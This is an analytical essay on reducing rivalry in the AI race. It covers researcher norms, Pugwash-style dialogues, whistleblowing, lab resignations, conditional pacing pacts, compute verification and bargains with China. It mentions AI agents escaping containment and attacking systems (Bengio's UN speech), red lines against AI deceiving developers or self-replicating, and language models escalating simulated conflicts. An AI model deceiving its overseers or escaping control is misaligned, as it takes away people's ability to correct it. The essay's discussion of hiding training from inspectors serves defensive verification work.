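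*One Schema, Two Verdicts* describes a better design, in which people judge the same AI model after being told that it comes from their own country, a rival power or an international open-source community. Because the model is always the same, its quality cannot explain a difference in the verdicts. The international label serves as a neutral baseline. A preference for the domestic model over the international one would suggest attachment to one's country, while a preference for the international model over the rival's would suggest hostility or fear. To separate hostility from fear, the researchers would have to add a rival that nobody has reason to fear.

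Money, career and belief usually all give a company's employees reason to stay and build the next model. We can tell these motives apart only when they conflict, as they did for Coxon, but people who resign in public are unusual. The motives of those who stayed and are training the models are much harder to know.

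## Changing what researchers expect of one another

A heavy fine may stop a company that races for money, but it won't persuade a researcher who believes her lab is protecting the world from less careful labs. Some reformers therefore try to change what researchers want, whom they trust, and what they expect their colleagues and rivals to do.

### Outside pressure and inner motivation

Baum (2017), in *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, distinguishes two ways of getting developers to choose designs that benefit society. Extrinsic measures, such as laws and grants, push or pay developers to do so even if they don't want to, while intrinsic measures make them want to. Baum thinks developers' attitudes can determine whether a law works. Laws that require people to clean up after their dogs succeed with hardly any enforcement, apparently because owners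 accept them. A ban on flag burning, however, might lead people to burn more flags, because it would turn the act into a protest.

Baum found little research on how to promote beneficial AI, so he borrowed examples from other fields. *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) provides better evidence that a penalty can backfire. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini had six Israeli day-care centres start fining parents who collected their children late. Late pick-ups roughly doubled, and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents who had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting seem to have decided that they were now paying for the time. In the earlier model of companies that copy success, a fine simply makes recklessness less profitable. A small fine could also lead a real AI company to treat recklessness as a business expense rather than a disgrace. But the day-care fine was very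 low, so the study provides little evidence about severe penalties.

Baum also recommends using messengers whom developers respect. Examples from physics and biology support him. Szilard was right about fission in 1939, but Joliot's group knew him as a refugee on the fringes of Columbia physics. Berg, who headed the 1974 appeal for a moratorium, was a leading biologist and was postponing his own experiments.

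But the person a lab's staff trust most is usually a colleague, who may share their reasons for thinking well of the lab. Someone respected at one company also doesn't easily gain the same respect at another.

Sometimes people already agree but don't know it. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, found that most young married men they surveyed in Riyadh privately supported women working outside the home, but underestimated how many other men did. The researchers told half of them the true figure. Of the men who were told, 32% signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the others.

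AI labs may have a similar problem. Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers express fears in private that they tone down for the press. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, responded that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). A junior researcher who thinks she is unusually worried will probably keep quiet, but she can learn otherwise from a public statement with more than a thousand names on it. Even then, she can't slow the lab down by herself, whereas a man in Riyadh could act on what he had learned by filling in a form.

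### The Pugwash conferences

Meetings between scientists from rival countries are meant to correct the same kind of mistake. In July 1957, 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Rotblat, who had left Los Alamos in 1944, helped organise the meeting and many that followed. Participants came as individuals and talked in private, so they could try out ideas that a diplomat could not raise without committing a government, and then take the other side's reactions home.

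In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista credits Pugwash and similar contacts with helping to bring about two agreements. One was the 1963 treaty limiting nuclear tests. In 1962, American and Soviet participants suggested placing sealed, automatic earthquake detectors in each other's countries, so that fewer foreign inspectors would be needed to catch secret underground explosions. That December, Khrushchev offered to accept three such stations. The governments still couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow, so the treaty left underground testing legal.

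The other agreement limited missile defences. American scientists argued throughout the 1960s that such defences would speed up the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to get through the other's. Many of their Soviet colleagues found this absurd at first, since shooting down a missile seemed obviously peaceful. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the argument when American leaders put it to him in 1967, but five years later the two countries signed the treaty. By then, Soviet scientists had learned to see their own country's defences as the other side saw them, which the security dilemma makes difficult. Cost and doubts about whether the defences would work also pushed both governments towards the treaty, so nobody can say how much the scientists contributed.

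Evangelista finds that Soviet scientists struggled to reach the few people who made decisions, but those who succeeded could change policy quickly. American scientists could talk to many officials and politicians, but just as many opponents were doing the same.

Pugwash had clear limits. Soviet authorities decided who could attend, and a US Senate subcommittee warned in 1961 that the conferences served communist propaganda. Friendly contact was also a poor way to discover secrets. Pugwash scientists discussed biological weapons while the Soviet Union was secretly expanding its programme to make them.

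### Chinese and Western AI scientists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety follow the Pugwash model closely. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing helped start them in England in October 2023. By July 2025 there had been further meetings in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. In Beijing the participants agreed on red lines that no AI system should cross, including deceiving its developers and copying or improving itself without human approval. In Venice they asked governments to prepare for AI emergencies and to make developers show that their models are safe.

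An American who assumes that nobody in China worries about losing control of AI can learn from these statements that some of the country's most eminent computer scientists do. In the assurance game, that should raise p, the probability he assigns to China holding back, but not by much, because professors don't decide what the Chinese government will do.

The participants have access to their governments. Xi Jinping wrote Yao a personal letter in 2024, and Bengio chairs an international report on AI safety that some thirty countries support. It is harder to show that the participants have influenced policy. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but other unofficial groups of Americans and Chinese had been discussing military AI for years. The agreement also did not require any lab to build less.

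Cold War physicists also had an advantage that these scientists lack. Many had designed the weapons, and their governments depended on them for advice. Companies now build the most capable AI, while most of the scientists at the dialogues work at universities. In October 2026, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton joined 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). A regulator could constrain the companies directly, but only if governments gave it the power.

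### Codes and collective refusal

Doctors and engineers know from their professional codes what colleagues will and won't do. *Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI* (2025) asks scientists to work together to develop ethical norms for AI research, and to use and publicise the work of developers who follow those norms.

A written code of ethics does little on its own. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 105 professional software developers and 63 students a series of ethical dilemmas, after showing some of them the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, the field's main professional society. Reading the code did not significantly change their decisions. The study tested only the effect of reading the code, though, and a code matters more when colleagues refuse to work with those who break it.

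In April 2018 more than fifty AI researchers from about thirty countries announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university that had opened a research centre with an arms manufacturer. Within days the university's president promised that KAIST would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, and the researchers ended the boycott. KAIST said it had never intended to build such weapons, so the promise required little of it, but the university plainly cared about its standing with foreign colleagues.

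Refusal works less well against a government that can hire somebody else. In the mid-1980s thousands of American scientists, including more than half the professors in the country's top twenty physics departments, pledged not to take money from President Reagan's missile defence programme. The pledge may have helped the programme's critics in Congress, but the work went ahead with other researchers.

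Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, ask researchers to do more than refuse. They argue that nuclear arms control succeeded partly because experts found ways to measure what the treaties banned. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked like it from outside, so inspectors told the two apart by the neutrons their warheads emitted. Nobody has a comparable instrument for predicting how a military AI model will behave in a crisis. In one simulation the paper cites, all five language models playing national leaders escalated conflicts, in some cases suddenly. Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers and arms control specialists to invent the missing tests together and to form what political scientists call an epistemic community, a network of experts who share knowledge, methods for checking it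 and common aims.

Fujimoto and Benz admit that countries may refuse to reveal their military weaknesses, and that members of the Biological Weapons Convention have failed for decades to agree on inspections. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. An epistemic community can develop an inspection method before governments want one, as the Pugwash scientists did with their earthquake detectors, but it can't make governments want to use it.

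Automation may also take away researchers' power to refuse. Fujimoto and Benz recall Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 treated a computer's warning of American missiles as a false alarm instead of passing it up the chain of command. They ask whether automated systems would leave room for such disobedience. The question applies to AI labs too. Google's staff had power over Project Maven because good engineers were scarce, but AI now writes most of Anthropic's new code. The more research AI can do, the less a lab will lose when its staff walk out, so collective refusal will probably be weakest when it would matter most.

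### Reporting from inside

An employee can also stay and tell outsiders what the lab is doing. Rotblat thought that a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons should give every citizen the right and duty to report violations. He called this "societal verification". If two rival labs agree to hold back, each has less reason to fear being cheated if it knows that the other's staff would expose a breach.

The chance that someone reports a secret project depends heavily on the staff's loyalty. If a project needs 200 people and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. If the lab can pick people so devoted or so frightened that each has only a 0.1% chance, the figure falls to 18%. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet it ran for more than fifteen years before Pasechnik defected and described it. All of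 its staff knew how traitors were punished, and most knew little about the programme beyond their own task.

Democracies punish such people too, especially when national security is involved. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a technician, gave a British newspaper evidence of Israel's nuclear weapons. Israeli agents abducted him in Rome, and he spent eighteen years in prison.

AI companies have used money to discourage former employees from criticising them. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had made departing employees sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth. After the outcry OpenAI said that it would not take anyone's shares or enforce the promises. The next month thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind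 published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asked the labs to accept criticism, provide an anonymous way to report dangers, and not retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed.

California wrote part of this into a law that took effect in January 2026. The law bars frontier developers from punishing covered employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, and it requires the largest developers to give them an anonymous reporting channel. But the main protection covers staff whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks, so an engineer who notices something alarming may fall outside it. It also doesn't cover going to the press. And a law can't stop colleagues from shunning someone they consider disloyal, which may deter people in a close-knit lab as much as losing their jobs would. Baum's advice about norms applies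 here, because reporting will be rare until researchers see it as part of being a good colleague.

### Leaving or staying

Coxon quit Anthropic and went public at the same time, in a resignation post that Revkin (2026) reproduces in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*. Coxon wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but believed "no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". Without asking other researchers to resign, he asked whether they should stay quiet because AI was "happening anyway" or use the moment to call for different conditions.

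Coxon's departure had visible effects. Evan Hubinger and Marks backed him in public while remaining at Anthropic. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk, which grew when the heads of the labs called for a slowdown days later. Amodei gave other reasons for his call, so Coxon may not have caused it. But Coxon was the kind of messenger Baum recommends, an insider with three years at two rival labs and no further stake in either argument.

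In October, Bengio (2026) went further in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He concedes that people inside have information and resources that the public lacks, but argues that safety work at the labs isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes gives way to the aim of making the next model easier to release. He also writes that for years he told himself the dangers of AI were remote, because he needed to believe it to keep doing the work he loved. Bengio had his own reason to want people to leave, since he was recruiting for LawZero, his non-profit AI lab, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million.

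Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, made the opposite case in an interview with Robert Wiblin that July. He rejected the idea that the labs were in a prisoner's dilemma. In his view too many developers did not believe in the risks, or did not mind them, and would be delighted if Anthropic stopped. Even if everyone who thought as he did avoided AI companies, he expected progress to slow only slightly. Meanwhile the field would lose people who could invent cheap safety measures for other labs to copy. (Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, which gives him a large financial stake in the company.)

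Suppose 30 of a lab's 100 researchers are seriously worried about safety, and 20 of those leave. If the lab replaces them with people who aren't worried, it works as fast as before, and the share who are worried falls from 30% to 10%. If it can't replace them, the share falls to 12.5%, but the lab has only 80 researchers. Karnofsky's argument is strongest in the first case, while Bengio's is stronger in the second, or if the worried researchers had little influence anyway.

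Some of Karnofsky's premises look weaker than they did in 2025, because Altman, Musk and Hassabis have since endorsed slowing down. Either they changed their minds, Karnofsky misjudged them, or they didn't mean it. Which of these is true matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to resign.

Staying can also change what a person believes. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed this when he moved to Anthropic in late 2025 to help design the character of its AI. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and writes that only the prospect of someone else building superintelligence could justify trying to build it. He worried that colleagues and company shares would distort his judgement, so he planned to keep talking to people with other views and to stay financially able to leave. He also negotiated the freedom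 to write about AI without the company's approval, except when writing about his work there. These precautions are sensible, but they rely on him to notice when his judgement is distorted.

Shaya Zarkesh spent almost two years at Anthropic, where he came to lead a research infrastructure team. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) argues that the company's purpose gives it a reason to distrust its rivals, a distrust he thinks he failed to notice in himself until he had left. Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier by saying that others can't be trusted to lead, so the better it thinks of them, the harder its own speed is to defend. Employees who see themselves as altruists feel the same pressure, because a kinder view of OpenAI makes them less comfortable with their own work. If he is right, belief in one's own lab not only licenses racing but also creates hostility toward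 rivals, even among people who began with none. Zarkesh has an interest as well, since someone who has quit would like to think that quitting was right.

Joe Benton took a course between the two choices when he left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR, the non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes former colleagues who feel trapped between stopping, which would let less conscientious people replace them, and continuing, which may make them part of enormous harm. He thinks politicians won't support restraint while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening at the frontier. An evaluator who knows how a lab works can help outsiders see this, and keeps some of the access that Bengio's recruits would give up. But METR sees only what the labs or the law allow, and it can't hire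 everyone who is uneasy.

### Appeals to a common humanity

Reformers have also tried to persuade people to think of the whole species as "us". Frédéric Joliot took part in two such attempts, with very different results. In 1950 Joliot, a Communist and the president of a Soviet-backed peace movement, launched the Stockholm Appeal for a ban on nuclear weapons. Its organisers claimed hundreds of millions of signatures. Western governments dismissed it as propaganda, with some reason, since the United States had far more bombs to give up. Five years later Joliot signed a manifesto in which Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein urged readers to "remember your humanity, and forget the rest". Russell had deliberately sought signers with opposing politics, and the manifesto led to the first Pugwash conference.

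Rivals judge an appeal partly by who gains from it. In 1946 Bernard Baruch told the United Nations that it had to choose between "the quick and the dead", and offered to put the American bomb under international control. Although Bengio blames the plan's failure on a race that neither side would leave first, Soviet leaders saw the plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. The United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union would have had to accept inspections and give up its veto over punishments.

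The latest appeal was *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* in September 2026. Bengio described AI agents that had escaped containment and attacked computer systems, and said that none of the Council's members would choose this threat. Altman and Amodei gave similar warnings. A runaway AI resembles the broken water supply at Robbers Cave more than most dangers do, but the boys could see that the tap was dry, while governments still disagree about how likely the disaster is.

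Anthropic's campaign against chip sales to China also gives Chinese listeners reason to be wary. An appeal is easier to believe when the speaker gives something up. Zarkesh praises OpenAI for publishing its models' perplexity losses, a closely guarded measure of how well a model predicts text, to help the labs agree on a shared way of pacing. He calls this "a true olive branch", though he admits that OpenAI may favour a limit based on this measure because it would benefit from one. Even so, OpenAI gave its rivals useful information before any of them had promised to do the same.

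## Checks, bargains and conditional promises

An engineer who would hate to see a rival win can still support a slowdown if she is confident that the rival will slow down too. Several proposals therefore aim to make holding back less risky without changing people's loyalties. They range from promises that take effect only once everyone has signed to deals in which the leader compensates a laggard with technology.

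### The terms of a conditional promise

Anyone drafting a conditional commitment has to settle who must join, what triggers the restraint, who decides whether that has happened, and how the restraint ends. Suppose labs A, B and C draft one with these terms:

- Nobody is bound until all three labs have signed.
- An outside tester gives every new model the same hundred AI research tasks. If any model completes 80 of them without help, all three labs stop training larger models.
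- The tester alone decides whether a model has passed that mark and whether a lab has broken the rules.
- Training resumes after 90 days, or earlier if the tester finds a breach.

A signs in March and B in April. Both keep training at full speed while C hesitates, so they lose nothing by signing early. With the payoffs of the earlier prisoner's dilemma, C chooses between joint restraint, worth 3, and a joint race, worth 2. Racing alone would be worth 4, but A and B won't hold back unless C signs, so C should sign. Even if C bears its rivals ill will and subtracts w times each one's payoff from its own, it should still sign as long as w is below 0.5.

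This kind of promise solves the problem of going first, but it doesn't prevent cheating. Once all three have signed, C could get 4 by training in secret. Any lab can also block the agreement by refusing to sign. If each has an independent 80% chance of signing, three labs will all sign 51% of the time and ten labs only 11%. An agreement among fewer labs is more likely to get every signature, but it leaves out labs that could catch up during the pause.

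In 2023, Alaga and Schuett proposed a scheme of this kind in *Coordinated pausing*. When a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses, and other developers are told and pause related work. They resume only after adding adequate safeguards. A lab that finds a danger halts its own work as well as its rivals', so it has a reason not to look very hard. Alaga and Schuett discuss having a single auditor test every lab's models as one remedy.

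Five state legislators who had sponsored AI safety laws asked the labs for a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" on 3 September 2026, nine days before the heads of the labs endorsed slowing down. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) asked for the framework to be "jointly negotiated and independently verifiable" and left all the terms to the labs.

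### When the trigger is unclear

The promise could instead use the words "a significantly more capable model" in place of the tester's score. In that version, A finishes a model in May that it regards as a minor update and carries on training. B thinks the model plainly crossed the line, decides A has broken the promise, and starts a larger training run in June. C notices only B's run, because it is bigger, and blames B. Each lab can now say another broke the promise first, and its staff will probably believe it.

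Real proposals for pacing AI development are vague. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that no one knows what pacing means or how to implement it. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies to "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities" and covers only "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". These vague terms do little harm while no other lab's restraint depends on Anthropic's. In a pact, however, a lab could decide that its new model was not an advance, or classify work on training efficiency as safety research. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that the wait is too short. Over six more generations of models, which he calls an optimistic assumption, the waits would total 12 weeks.

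A numerical trigger causes fewer disputes but is easier to exploit, because a lab can keep its model just below 80 tasks. The tester can make this harder by keeping the tasks secret and changing them. The labs could also agree to take any complaint to the tester and wait for an answer before resuming work. In the example, B would then have learned in May whether A's model counted.

### How good the checks must be

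Even in the prisoner's dilemma, imperfect checks can keep a promise stable. Suppose A considers cheating. With probability d, B finds out early enough to start racing too, and A gets 2. Otherwise A races alone and gets 4. Cheating yields 4 − 2d on average and keeping the promise yields 3, so A does better by keeping it when d is above 50%.

With ill will of w on both sides, the chance of detection has to exceed (1 + 3w) / (2 + 2w):

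| Ill will (w) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of timely detection needed | 50% | 67% | 83% | 100% |

Bitter rivals therefore need much better inspections than indifferent ones, even when the technology and the agreement are the same. Inspectors also have to detect violations in time, because discovering a secret training run after the model is finished may be too late to help.

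### Chips, data centres and training runs

Ideally, inspectors would look for dangerous AI directly, but researchers don't understand the dangers well enough to write a rule for this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) instead proposes checking that nobody is using AI chips for large training runs. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, write that inspectors have to confirm what each side says about its declared data centres and make sure that it has no others.

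Declared data centres are easier to check than undeclared ones. According to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Researchers are trying to close that gap. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the electric current that an Nvidia H200 chip draws, including when training is hidden in work declared as everyday use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a whole cluster of chips and the outside world, so that the two sides don't need a processor they both trust.

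Ansari rates twenty hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. For example, counters built into chips to record how much computing the chips do would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely, or 5.5 to 8 years in total. Amodei was worried in September about what AI could do much sooner, within 6 to 12 months.

A cruder method is available sooner. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that when inspectors can't tell what a data centre is doing, they can have its power cut and check that it stays off. New chips are also fairly easy to track, because one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes almost all the advanced processors, and only three companies make the fast memory they need.

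Chips that already exist are harder to account for. The research group Epoch AI estimated that there were 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. It traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them, but located the data centres of only 15%. Epoch AI used public sources and looked only for large sites, so an intelligence service should do better. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten think that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

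Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a site of that size takes about 29 days to reach 10²⁵ operations, the level above which the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The best current models take far more operations to train, but the number needed for a given level of performance falls as training methods improve. If it fell threefold each year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years.

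A government might also hide its chips in unusual places, such as underwater data centers. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody had seriously investigated how easy such sites would be to detect.

The usual reply to worries about secret projects is that a cheat has to evade several kinds of detection at once. Baker and colleagues list six, three of which depend on people and need little new technology: whistleblowers, staff interviews and spying. If each of these three has an independent 50% chance of exposing a project, the chance that at least one does is 87.5%. But whistleblowing and interviews may fail if a government staffs the project with loyal people. If both fail, only spying is left and the chance drops to 50%.

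By the earlier table, 87.5% would be enough for rivals with a w of 0.5, while 50% would barely be enough for rivals with no ill will. Strong loyalties therefore weaken an agreement both by raising the standard that inspections have to meet and by making inspections less likely to meet it.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Outsiders who work inside a lab can see things that satellites can't. The first step of Amodei's September plan was for every frontier lab to take in a team of independent evaluators. Huamani and Chan (2026) report in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that these evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. They would examine both the finished models and how the lab trains them, check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents. In the three-lab example, an evaluator at A could have seen whether A's new model really was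 a minor update.

Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have influence only because governments can severely punish a bank. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told Huamani and Chan that the arrangement would be "company-controlled" until the labs settled and published their commitments.

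A conditional promise could supply part of the missing penalty. If the other labs have promised to hold back only while A does, an evaluator's report that A has cheated releases them, and A loses its advantage. But this would restart the race for everyone, so rivals might overlook a small breach, and A might count on that. A fine would penalize only A. In November Amodei proposed legally requiring embedded evaluators, along with risk assessments, testing and audits, and limits on speed.

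Evaluators may also come to share the outlook of the people they work alongside every day. The labs could rotate them, though each new team would need time to learn how the company works.

### Four levels of agreement

Evaluators inside American labs can't show what is happening in China. For agreements between rival governments, Amodei's September essay set out four levels, from the most feasible to the most difficult:

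| Agreement | What each country gives up | What the other has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Ban narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons | Little that it openly wants | Small projects that are easy to hide |
| Test models before release | Some time, and some secrecy about its models | That the tests are honest and cover the model actually released |
| Set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement | The fastest way to extend or close a lead | What researchers are using their chips for |
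| Pace all AI development, or pause it | Much of its chance to get ahead | How much computing the country does in total |

A ban on dangerous uses is easiest to accept because hardly any government wants terrorists to have biological weapons. Testing is harder to accept because a test can delay a release and reveal what a model can do. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei had already proposed mandatory outside testing in the United States for four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three). Under his proposal, the government could block models that failed. An international version would need American and Chinese officials to believe each other's results.

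A speed limit is harder because a cheater's lead grows over time. Suppose two countries agree to improve their AI by no more than 5% a month, but one secretly improves its AI by 10% a month. After a year, its AI is 75% better than its rival's. Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage, and compares the idea to Cold War limits on missiles, which left each country able to deter the other. However, inspectors could count missiles, whereas they would have to look inside a lab to tell research on better AI from other work.

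A full pause requires each country to give up the most, including uses of AI unrelated to weapons, and to trust that the other has no hidden programme.

This order reflects how much governments would have to give up. Ranking by ease of checking would give a different order. The Biological Weapons Convention banned something narrow and obviously dangerous, yet the Soviet Union broke it for almost two decades. A pause would be easier to check at declared data centres, because inspectors can confirm that a building is drawing no power without learning anything about the models inside. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes a simple limit of this kind on how many gigawatts of new data centres the US and China may each build. Satellites can see sites that large, but the limit would not restrict what researchers do with the chips they already have.

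### Reassuring a rival that it will survive

Some rivals may fear what the winner would do more than they mind losing. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could reassure other countries if it seemed likely to get powerful AI first. By "restraint" they mean not using such AI to threaten another country's survival. The United States could promise this without slowing down, so even an official who badly wanted it to stay ahead could support the promise. The aim is to make a rival less likely to attack before the AI is ready.

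A rival has little reason to believe a promise alone, so Patell and Guest look for ways to make it believable. One is "tying hands", which means ensuring that America would suffer for breaking its promise, for instance by making the promise publicly so that a breach would damage its reputation. Another is a "foreclosure guarantee", a step after which America would find it very difficult or impossible to threaten the rival's survival. Their more practical ideas include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that govern how AI models behave.

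Two things make such promises hard to believe. A loss of reputation that would deter a government today may look trivial once AI can give it overwhelming power. Governments also change, so one president's sincere promise is little evidence of what the next will do.

A rival may not need complete reassurance. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50% chance that AI could give any country dominance over its rivals, a 50% chance that America would then be the country to get it, and a 60% chance that America would use it to destroy their state. The combined risk is 15%. If American promises halve the 60% to 30%, the combined risk falls to 7.5%, and leaders who would start a preventive war only if the risk were above 10% would wait. If they were already certain that AI could give dominance and that America would get it, the same promises would leave the risk at 30%, and they would still attack. Reassurance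 therefore works best early, while rivals are unsure what AI can do.

### Technology in return for restraint

A leader can also offer the laggard something for staying out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, models a deal in which the laggard gives up one dangerous kind of research and the leader shares other discoveries.

Paying the laggard to stop racing works less well than sharing knowledge with it. If the leader pays all at once, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop paying once it is too far ahead for the laggard to threaten to catch up, and the laggard can foresee this and refuse the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard strong enough to resume racing if the leader breaks the deal, so both sides have a continuing reason to keep it. Stafford and Trager find that sharing knowledge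 can work even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

The deal also depends on how far the laggard trails the leader. A made-up example shows why. Let q be the laggard's chance of winning if it races. We measure each side's gains and losses against a world in which the leader develops AI alone and shares nothing.

| | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| The laggard races | −(100q + 10) | +(100q + 5) |
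| The laggard holds back in return for technology | −20 | +40 |

The leader prefers the deal when q is above 10%, and the laggard prefers it when q is below 35%. Below 10%, the laggard still races, but it is so unlikely to win that the leader would rather tolerate the race than share anything. Above 35%, the laggard's chance of winning is too good to give up for the technology on offer, and sharing much more might help the laggard catch up.

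Stafford and Trager's fuller model has a similar pattern. When everyday advances in AI bring little benefit, the laggard only has to be far enough behind. When they bring more, and being first to transformative AI matters greatly, the laggard must be close enough to make the leader bargain.

Ill will leaves less room for a deal. At w = 0.5, the range in the example shrinks from 10–35% to about 18–27%. At w = 1 it disappears, because anything that helps one side hurts the other just as much.

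The draft's precedent is the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that gave up nuclear weapons got help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries can build such weapons, but only nine have. Alliances also helped, since many countries could rely on American protection. Critics of the treaty worry that civilian help spread knowledge useful for weapons. That objection would be stronger for an AI deal, because a model that is good at ordinary programming is also useful for building better AI.

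Some bargains rely on threats as well. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks China will never agree to a pace that keeps it permanently in second place. Salib wants the United States to be ready to push China towards a mutual deal by restricting trade. A threat could help if China's leaders would rather race than negotiate, but it could also convince them that the United States wants to hold China back whatever they agree to.

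### Antitrust law and who writes the rules

Rival companies within one country have a legal problem that rival governments don't. Amodei asked for a waiver in September because antitrust (competition) law could forbid a pact to delay new models. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, adds that labs might share sensitive business information or divide up the market while discussing safety. Even if these fears are exaggerated, a company's lawyers may advise it not to take part. Felstead wants Congress or the regulators to specify which kinds of cooperation are allowed. Candidates include joint safety tests, reports of near-misses, and an agreement to pause when a model crosses a danger threshold.

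*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the labs' request for an exemption a ruse. Altman gave that suspicion some support when he said that OpenAI didn't have to wait for an exemption before addressing safety. A lab can take its own precautions without one, but that doesn't settle whether several labs may agree on a common speed.

Another objection is that a few companies would be writing the rules for everyone. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, said that rules for such an important technology could not come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". Cohere competes with those companies, so both he and they have an interest in the matter. A common limit on the pace of development also tends to favor whoever is ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning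 the race when Amodei proposed slowing it.

A narrow exemption would meet part of the objection. The government could publicly approve each agreement for a limited time, let newcomers join on equal terms, and keep the ban on discussing prices or customers. It could also set the speed limit by law, so the labs would not need to agree on one. Bores and colleagues asked the labs to negotiate first only because they expected AI to move faster than governments, and they said a pact should not replace legislation.

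### Chip controls as a bargaining tool

Chip controls give the United States more time to be careful, but they give China a reason to distrust any American offer. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest that the United States could also gain time by slowing its own labs. Chinese companies learn from American models by copying their outputs, and may steal the models or the methods behind them, so a slowdown would leave them less to copy or steal.

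In the earlier example, an eight-month lead gave American labs at most eight extra months. If a quarter of China's speed had come from the American labs' work, stopping completely would give them nearly eleven. The added months would not require any new restriction on China, but nobody has established how large the effect would be.

Controls may also make later inspections harder. Inspectors can track new chips because so few companies make them, but each restriction gives China another reason to build its own chip industry. Ansari warns that the period when chipmaking is concentrated enough for such checks is getting shorter. In the meantime, the controls can still help by keeping chips out of secret projects.

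Baker and colleagues suggest that the United States could replace broad export bans with checks on how buyers use each chip. American companies would regain some sales, and China would get chips it cannot yet make in sufficient numbers. For this to work, China would have to accept monitoring equipment that its own experts had examined, and the United States would have to believe that the equipment could not be fooled. The United States could allow the sale of a small number of chips at first and more as inspections succeeded, so that neither government had to trust the other with much at the start.
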